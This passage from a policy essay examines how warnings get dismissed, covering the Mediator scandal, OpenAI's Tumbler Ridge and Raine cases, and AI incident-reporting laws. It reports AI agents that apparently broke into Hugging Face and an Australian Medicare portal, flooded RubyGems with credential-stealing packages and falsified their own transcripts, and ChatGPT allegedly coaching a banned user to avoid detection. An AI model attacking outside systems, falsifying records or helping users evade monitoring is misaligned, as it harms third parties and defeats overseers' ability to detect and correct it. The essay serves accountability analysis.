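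Official inquiries and courts have since examined what the company and the regulator knew. France's social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, concluded in January 2011 that the regulator could have withdrawn Mediator as early as 1999. The administrative courts held the French state liable for failing to act from July 7, 1999 at the latest, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, confirmed this in 2016.

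In March 2021 the Paris criminal court found that Servier had had enough information since 1995 to understand that the drug could kill, and convicted the company of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter. It also convicted the regulator of involuntary manslaughter through negligence. In December 2023 an appeal court added a fraud conviction against Servier, which the company then challenged at France's highest criminal court. Servier has maintained that it did not know of the risk before 2009.

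The dates 1995 and 1999 are compatible because the criminal court asked when the company had enough information to recognise the danger, while the administrative courts asked when the evidence obliged the state to act. The courts had to infer awareness years later from scientific papers, minutes and letters, and neither date shows when a particular person read a warning and rejected it.

"Unanswered" describes the regulator's handling of the warnings for much of the decade after 1999 better than "dismissed" does. The regulator received the warnings and experts discussed them, but the inquiry continued and the drug stayed on sale. A committee can keep asking for more data without ever saying that it has rejected a warning. The criminal court's findings support "dismissed" for the company, but labeling each manager's response would require evidence about that manager.

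Today's European rules would have made this drift harder and made it much easier to see who was waiting for what. Once a regulator had validated the signal, somebody would have had to confirm it within 30 days or give a reason for refusing. If PRAC had then examined it, each request for more data would have appeared in a published recommendation. The result might still have been the same, because PRAC can order several rounds of assessment and a company can carry an inconclusive signal over from one periodic report to the next.

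Counting reports would probably not have been enough, because few doctors connected valve damage with Mediator and unreported cases cannot raise a PRR. Mediator's chemical similarity to fenfluramine was a stronger clue. It gave anyone who grouped the two drugs together in 1997 a reason to worry before the first French valve case was reported. IGAS criticised Servier for presenting Mediator as a treatment for metabolic disease and playing down its relationship to appetite suppressants. The evidence that finally got Mediator withdrawn came from people who searched for cases. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, searched hospital records for patients with valve damage who had taken the drug, and researchers at the national health insurer then compared about a million people with diabetes.

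### An AI product is harder to identify

Analysts could count Mediator's cases only if they could tell when two reports were about the same drug and the same kind of harm. European drug regulators and companies use a shared medical dictionary to describe reactions and international standards to identify products, substances and doses. In the United States, a medical device's identifier has a fixed part that identifies the maker and the version or model, and a variable part that can include the batch or serial number.

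AI has no common case report of this kind. Some AI laws set reporting deadlines for companies, but two companies could describe the same failure using different categories and product names, so nobody could calculate a meaningful PRR from their reports. The four minimum facts would be fairly easy to adapt as a reporter, an affected person, a suspected harm and an AI system. Near misses would need an exception like the one in drug safety, where a report can leave out the patient if local rules require reporting a medication error that never reached one.

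Identifying the AI system is much harder than identifying a drug. A tablet taken in March is chemically the same as one from the same batch taken in April. The pharmacy chain's chatbot depends on an underlying model, the chain's written instructions to it, a safety filter and a database of medicines, and the chain or its suppliers can change any of these overnight. If the chatbot recommends a double dose on Monday and the correct dose on Tuesday, an analyst cannot identify the dangerous version from a report that gives only the chatbot's brand name.

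Brand names can also hide a shared fault, as they did with Mediator and fenfluramine. A bank's assistant and a pharmacy's chatbot may run on the same model, so two complaints that look unrelated could be cases of one problem. A useful report would have to identify both the model and the company's set-up, so that analysts could count cases by either. Often only the supplier knows which version of the model was running at the time, so the pharmacy chain would have to get this from the supplier before it could fill in the form.

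## When dismissing a warning was a reasonable decision

Drug regulators close many safety signals without taking action, and doctors are often right to override a medication alert, so a record that someone dismissed a warning does not prove they were at fault. A fair judgement also has to weigh the downsides of acting on the warning, which people find hard to do once they know that somebody died.

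### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

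O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. Based on what OpenAI could see at the time, she wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

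The Wall Street Journal had already reported that OpenAI employees disagreed about whether to contact police. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's story, reports that over several days Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it.

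The warning therefore has a different label at each level. The employees who urged a referral passed it on to their managers. The managers accepted it as a reason to ban the account but dismissed it as a reason to call the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the only people in this chain who could have visited her at home, never received it.

OpenAI and the people suing it still dispute who made the final decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that 30 people who were at the school sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely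 false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, but in his published reply he did not name the person who decided.

### Three versions of one threshold

OpenAI and its staff have described the test for a police referral in at least three ways. A spokeswoman told the Journal that it required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent *planning*, which is narrower, because a person can be dangerous without a plan. The third description is from a policy summary that OpenAI published in August 2025, two months after the ban. As Mother Jones (2026) quotes it, OpenAI "may" refer a case if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, so even a case that met this test would not have had to go to the police.

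Whether the managers applied their own rule correctly could depend on these differences. They may have been right that the messages fell short if the rule required signs of planning, but the employees who objected had a stronger case if it required signs of risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that these employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is nearly the spokeswoman's wording. The employees may have applied the same test as their managers and reached the opposite conclusion.

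A manager who correctly applied a bad threshold bears less responsibility than one who misapplied a good threshold, because most of it belongs to whoever set the bad threshold.

### What OpenAI could see in June 2025

Much of what the public now knows about Van Rootselaar was not in front of OpenAI's reviewers. According to Mother Jones, she had a history of involuntary hospitalisation. Police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns from the home and later returned them. (The attack involved other guns.)

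OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations, so they had less reason for alarm than the police, who could have combined the conversations with what they already knew. A company that considers only whether a chat is convincing by itself will withhold information that might be decisive for someone who knows more. This is a good argument against OpenAI's 2025 threshold, even without knowing about the shooting. But the police already had several warning signs, and nobody can establish whether one more would have changed what they did.

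After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only once her name was public. In September, Mother Jones published what it described as extracts from both accounts, including an exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly advised her how to avoid being flagged again. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

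Anything she wrote after the ban is irrelevant to whether the June decision was reasonable, though it is relevant to whether OpenAI was good at spotting banned users who came back. Mark Follman, the journalist behind the report, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that the company had declined to say whether its systems ever flagged the second account. A flag that nobody read would be an unseen warning, while the lack of any flag would suggest that the detector failed.

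### The apology and the new rules

In a letter dated April 23, Altman told the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Altman wrote the apology knowing what had happened, so it is poor evidence about how the case looked in June 2025.

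The change in policy is better evidence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

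O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have reviewed recently closed cases, as a drug regulator can when its reason for rejecting a signal no longer holds. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for one in March, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

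In April, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found on their platforms, according to The Next Web, and the law has not changed since. In June, the federal government introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. It would require chatbot companies to identify and reduce risks of harm, and a new commission would enforce these duties. Section 51 would require the companies to interrupt a chat immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, according to *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critical opinion article in the Epoch Times.

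Interrupting a chat is a weaker step than the ban OpenAI imposed, which Van Rootselaar got around by opening a new account. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).

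On September 21, British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California, seeking damages and court-ordered safeguards. The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police* notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

### Why most dismissals are correct

An invented example shows the difficulty reviewers face. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other users. Human reviewers then keep 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

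| | Planning an attack | Not planning one |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Kept by reviewers | 72 | About 1,000 |
| Closed by reviewers | 18 | About 99,000 |

This detector is far more accurate than most real ones are likely to be, but more than 99.9% of its flags are false because planners are so rare. The reviewers sort the flags very well, but only about one in 15 of the cases they keep (72 of roughly 1,072) involves a real planner.

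The bottom row matters most for judging a dismissal. Reviewers close about 99,018 flags and are right about 99,000 of them, or 99.98%. The other 18 flags are for planners, and a reviewer looked at each one and closed it. If any of those 18 planners kills someone, journalists will find a flag, a review and a decision not to act. The 99,000 correct dismissals have the same records, but journalists won't write about them.

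The real number of false flags could be higher. OpenAI told Mother Jones that ChatGPT processes more than 2.5 billion queries a day. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of queries instead of users, it would produce about 250,000 false flags a day. OpenAI's August 2025 policy summary describes the reviewers as "a small team".

### The cost of acting on every flag

If the company in the example reported all 1,072 cases, it would give the police the private conversations of about 1,000 people who were not planning anything. Some of them would be novelists or teenagers showing off. Others would be people with violent thoughts who had no intention of acting on them and had perhaps never told anyone else. If users learned that such a confession could lead to a police visit, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, and the company would miss some real plans.

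Police visits can also do harm. OpenAI told the Journal that it wanted to avoid distressing people and their families by involving the police unnecessarily. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to the reports they receive. German still thinks AI companies should be liable when their chatbots encourage harm.

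Companies also have a self-interested reason for caution, since reporting many customers to the police may drive business away. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. The same decision can serve both privacy and profit, and only a record of the reasons could show which of them the managers discussed.

A lower threshold catches more planners and reports more innocent people. The next table, also with invented figures, uses the same detector but varies how readily the reviewers keep a case.

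| Reviewers' threshold | True flags kept | False flags kept | Planners reported | Others reported | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 55 |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 72 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 81 | 5,000 | 19 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 27 more planners and reports 900 more innocent people, or about 33 for each extra planner. The next step down catches only 9 more planners and reports another 4,000 innocent people, or about 444 for each. The planners who are easiest to detect are caught first, and those who remain look more and more like everyone else. Even the lowest threshold misses 19 planners, including the 10 that the detector never flagged.

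The value of the last step depends on how often a report prevents an attack and what happens to people who are wrongly reported. If one in three reports of real planners stops an attack, the lower threshold prevents three attacks and produces 4,000 false reports. Many people would accept this if a false report usually led to a phone call from a trained officer, but far fewer would if it led to an armed raid.

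A company also has options between doing nothing and calling the police. It can end a conversation, point the user to a crisis line, or ask an outside threat-assessment team of mental health and police specialists to look at the case. These steps do less harm to an innocent user, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them. A decision-maker who considered only a ban and a police report may have decided poorly even if they judged both options correctly.

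### Hundreds of flags and no known decision: *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in a San Francisco court. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

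In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product, partly by getting around its safety measures. It said he had shown signs of suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the allegations at that point.

OpenAI cannot defend the Raine case in the way it defends its June 2025 decision about Van Rootselaar. In that decision, it can argue that people read the messages and judged that they fell short of a threshold. The Raines do not identify anyone who read the flags on their son's messages. If nobody did, the warnings were unseen, and there is no individual's judgement to defend or criticise. An investigator would need to examine the earlier decision about what the system would do with a self-harm flag, and who made it. They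 would also need to confirm that the system produced the scores during the conversations, since someone could have run the messages through it later.

One flagged message is weak evidence, because a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet* might trigger a flag. A rising number of flags from one person over four months is much stronger evidence, but a system that scores each message separately may never detect the pattern. In its August 2025 policy summary, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Privacy is a reasonable ground for not involving the police, but a much weaker one for not ending a conversation or alerting a parent. The following month, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can send such alerts.

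### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Psychologists have measured how much people's judgements change once they learn how events turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told one group nothing about the result, and told each of the other groups that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. The students then estimated the probability of each outcome, based on the passage.

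All the students read the same passage. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The estimated chance of a stalemate ending in a peace settlement rose from 12.3% to 27.0% among students who believed it had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated how likely it had looked.

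Outcome bias affects how good a decision seems, whereas hindsight bias affects how likely an event seemed. Outcome bias can appear even when everyone knows the odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) tested for it in five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a doctor chose to perform a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Students rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died, although the odds and the doctor's knowledge were the same in both versions. Most of the students the researchers asked agreed that the outcome should not count, but it affected their ratings anyway.

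Experts do the same with cases from their own field. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and did not know the purpose of the study.

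In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. Many malpractice cases depend on this kind of expert opinion.

Outcome bias is easy to find in writing about Tumbler Ridge. The Next Web argues that OpenAI's executives presumably weighed the risks of reporting against those of staying silent and "got it catastrophically wrong". The result was catastrophic, but we can't tell from the number of deaths whether the executives weighed the risks wrongly.

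An investigator can reduce the bias by copying Caplan's design. OpenAI could take the June 2025 file, remove identifying details, and mix it with 50 other files that its reviewers closed that summer. Outside experts would then decide which files to refer, without knowing which user later killed someone. If most of them referred this file and few others, the dismissal was probably a mistake. If they referred 30 of the 51, the problem would be more OpenAI's threshold for referral than this decision. Some experts might recognise such a famous case, but the comparison would still be much fairer than reading the file alone.

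A company can also use hindsight bias as an excuse, by claiming that nobody could have known and that its critics are relying on hindsight. The employees who urged OpenAI to call the police weren't relying on hindsight, because they spoke up eight months before the shooting. Their dissent is the best public evidence that a reasonable person could have decided differently with the same information. It would be weaker evidence if some staff urged a police referral in 500 cases a year than if they did so in five.

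### Facts to record when the decision is made

Judging a dismissal fairly requires five facts from the time of the decision. The table shows how much of this information OpenAI has made public about June 2025.

| Fact | What to record | What is public about June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The messages and any other material that the decision-maker saw | Press descriptions of some messages; OpenAI has not published the file |
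| Threshold applied | The exact wording in force that day | Three descriptions that differ |
| Alternatives considered | Each option, including those between a ban and a police report | A ban and a police referral |
| Dissent | Who disagreed and on what grounds | Some employees urged a referral; their full arguments are not public |
| Reason | Why the evidence fell short, and what would have changed the answer | The case did not meet the threshold |

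The last row contains a conclusion instead of a reason. "Did not meet the threshold" could mean that Van Rootselaar named no target, that the reviewers took her messages for fiction, or that they believed her but saw no sign that she would act soon. A reader would need different evidence to judge whether each of these reasons was reasonable. OpenAI has published even less about why its on-call staff let a test run continue after the June 27 alert.

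People have to write these facts down before they know the outcome, because memory changes to fit it. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had. Managers who testify years later may sincerely remember doubts they never had, and dissenters may sincerely remember being certain when they weren't.

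A good record protects careful decision-makers as well as exposing careless ones. When nobody knows what a manager saw or thought, people will judge the decision almost entirely by its outcome. If the manager wrote "no target, no date, no sign of access to weapons; refer if any of these appears", people can at least judge that reasoning.

No company could write a full explanation for each of the 99,000 flags in the example, and reviewers who must give a reason for every routine alert soon start clicking one without thinking. For most flags, the score, the reviewer's name and a short reason would be enough. Recording the five facts is worth the effort when a reviewer has escalated a case or a colleague has objected to closing it. OpenAI's discussion of Van Rootselaar's account met both conditions, and one of the roughly dozen people involved could have spent ten minutes writing it up.

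## What AI reporting rules ask for

A company can record why it dismissed a warning without ever showing the record to an outsider. Reporting laws exist partly to get such information to a regulator after something goes wrong. To trace a warning, the regulator would need to know when the organisation became aware of the danger, whether anyone had warned of it earlier, who received those warnings, what they decided, and why. None of the six sets of rules and forms compared below covers all five questions, and four cover none of them.

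### Which rules apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The public can also file reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

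New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

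Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the company that provides the system must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

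Article 73 has little practical effect yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for the largest group (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to any system until then.

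Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Commission published a matching reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

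The other two are voluntary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 to help governments collect comparable information. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents drawn mainly from news stories.

### Five questions, six forms

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | When the organisation knew | Earlier warnings | Who received them | What they decided | Why |
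|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU Article 73, draft form | High-risk rules postponed | Yes | No | No | Only decisions after the incident | Only for not reporting, or not reviewing the risk assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | Article 55 in force; Code voluntary | No | Partly | Only if the company counts it in the chain of events | Mainly decisions after the incident | Partly, as a root cause |
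| OECD framework | Voluntary | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | No | No | No | No | No |

"No" means that the form has no dedicated item. A company could still volunteer the information in a free-text box.

California's SB 53 requires only four items in an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's list is identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have given the dates in July, written two sentences about agents attacking another company's servers, and answered yes to internal use. That report would have been accurate and complete without mentioning the message board that a team saw in May or the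 alert that on-call staff investigated in June.

California's list also omits the date of discovery, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date. An official with only the four items could not tell whether the report was on time. The drug and device rules define whose knowledge counts, but SB 53 does not. If an engineer notices an incident on Monday and a vice-president hears of it three weeks later, the company might argue for either date. New York's deadline could be even easier to postpone, because a company still debating whether an incident occurred has not yet determined that one did.

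Europe's draft form for Article 73 is better on dates. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has separate fields for the date the incident was detected and the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability". If the two dates are three weeks apart, the company took three weeks to recognise that it had to report. The AI Act calls these companies providers, so the Commission probably borrowed the second field from a form for medical device manufacturers. The form also has space for the name and contact details of the person who first reported the incident, whom an investigator could interview.

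But both dates concern the incident itself. If a tester had complained about the same fault two months earlier, neither field would show it.

The Code of Practice comes closest to covering earlier warnings. Signatories have to report the chain of events that led to the incident, and any related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. A company that took this seriously would include the alerts it ignored, but it could also list only what the software did, much as OpenAI did in its table of key technical events. The Code directs the root cause analysis at the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed, so a manager's reason for letting a test continue belongs there only if the company regards the manager as a safeguard.

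Most of the decisions recorded on these forms were made after the harm. Companies describe their fixes and any further investigations they plan. The Article 73 form also requires a rationale if the company concludes that an incident was not reportable, or that it does not need to review its risk assessment. These requirements resemble the US device rule on documenting a decision not to report. They show that a regulator can ask for reasons without making a form very long, but companies do not have to explain an earlier decision to carry on.

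Companies often find earlier warnings only after they start investigating. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20 and published the May and June warnings on August 26. A report would have been due on August 4 under SB 53's deadline. A California developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. The Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. This gives a company time to find earlier warnings and removes an excuse for leaving them out.

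The OECD framework has 29 criteria, mostly about the harm, the people affected and the AI system. It covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, so an organisation could use it to report a warning before anyone is hurt. But if harm followed, the report on that harm would have no dedicated place to explain who had known about the earlier report or what they had done about it.

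Entry 1375 in the AI Incident Database covers OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge account. The database can therefore include a dismissed warning, but in this case it relied on journalists having already uncovered it. None of the database's standard fields would have prompted OpenAI to report that a warning had been dismissed.

### Who would report the painkiller chatbot

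In the pharmacy chain example, a chatbot recommended twice the safe dose, a reviewer closed the alert, and a second customer later fell ill. Even if that customer spent two nights in hospital, the chain might have nothing to report under any of these laws. California's threshold for this kind of harm is far higher than one patient, and a chatbot that answers questions about medicines may not be a high-risk system under the AI Act.

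The company that supplied the model might have to report the incident in Europe, because the reporting duty covers serious harm to a person's health even if the model caused it indirectly. But the closed alert is in the pharmacy chain's system, and the supplier may never have heard of it. The supplier could then honestly submit an account that begins with the second customer's question. To get the warning into the report, a rule would have to require the business running a chatbot to give its alert history to the supplier or report to the regulator itself.

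### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

State officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The wording of the law makes this easy to understand. A critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

| Type of incident | What else the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
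|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Linked to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing known on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

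The first description covers the copying of model weights by a thief only if someone is physically hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. The law sets the same condition for loss of control.

The fourth description is the only one that does not require harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which sounds like deceiving the developer. The agents were taking a hacking test, ExploitGym, but it was designed to elicit attacks on software, not attempts to fool OpenAI. It is harder to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute argues that developers cannot do so with confidence. A developer that decides the risk has not increased has nothing to report, and SB 53 doesn't require it to file its reasoning.

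The training threshold could have been another obstacle. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require reports about models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model mainly responsible exceeded that.

The law did not cover the break-in, mostly because of the amount and type of harm. Some say it was because the model was unreleased, but the definition of a frontier model does not mention release. The report form also has an item for internal use, so lawmakers plainly expected some reports about unreleased models.

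A second reporting channel in SB 53 might have revealed some of this. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, so a developer that examines the risks less closely will have less to report. Developers must also publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a published procedure doesn't show whether anyone followed it on June 27.

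### Does Europe cover models that never went on sale?

OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Whether it had to is disputed, for two reasons.

The AI Act was written mainly for finished AI systems, and its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen passwords and copied code do not fit easily into these categories. The Commission's draft guidance discusses property in terms of repair costs and purchase price, which suggests it means physical objects. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but its $1 billion threshold makes that of little use here.

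The Commission has tried to fill the gap. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models both treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. Both mention cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so a model can apparently be the attacker. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission enforces these rules and OpenAI signed the Code, so this part of the argument for reporting is fairly strong.

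The harder problem is that Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union. The July 2026 changes kept that wording, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was an internal research model never intended for release, and The Next Web concludes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it.

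There are reasonable arguments that the duties apply before a model is sold. *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, part of the Act's introductory notes reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and development usually comes before a sale. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some legal writers think the duties apply during development if the company plans to sell the model in the EU, even if regulators cannot enforce them until launch. That reading would not cover a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

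Some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may have settled whether OpenAI had to report the incident, as the Act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for a reporting duty, and that a report about Sol would have to include the internal model, since leaving out the main attacker would make the report almost useless. This seems right, but the duty then depends on luck, because the case for it would have been much weaker if only the internal model had attacked Hugging Face or if OpenAI had released Sol in August.

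Even if the duty to report had been clear, a report would have come too late for Hugging Face. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on July 20, so its report was due by July 25, two weeks after the break-in began. What its staff had seen in May and June would not have started the five-day period, because there was no serious incident to report yet.

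OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about another event in May. Its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. This may have been the clearest early sign that OpenAI's agents could harm outsiders. The company may have thought the law did not require a report, which would not have been an absurd reading of its wording.

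### Three months before Australia heard

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

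Knowing that the breach happened in June and that OpenAI called in September is not enough to establish what went wrong. OpenAI may have known within hours and withheld a warning, or its monitoring may have failed and it found the breach in old logs a few days before it called. To tell which happened, we need the date OpenAI became aware of the breach, which California's form also leaves out.

Whatever the explanation, for three months the Australian officials responsible for the portal had the authority to fix the weakness and check for themselves what the agent had taken, but lacked the information they needed to do so. A breach is also a warning to everyone else the same agents might reach. If anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach in June, they had evidence before July 11 that an agent could get into a stranger's computers. That is stronger evidence than any the company has said its incident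 leaders had at the time.

SB 53 and Article 55 would not have solved this problem, because they direct reports to authorities in California and the EU. Neither requires a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into. Data breach laws usually require whoever held the data to report a breach, but that organisation cannot report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

Regulators can pass on only some of what they receive. SB 53 lets California share reports with the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not provide for alerting other developers or foreign governments. The AI Act lets EU regulators share information with US counterparts, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office. Airlines had a similar gap in information sharing before NASA set up its shared reporting system.

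### What reformers want to change

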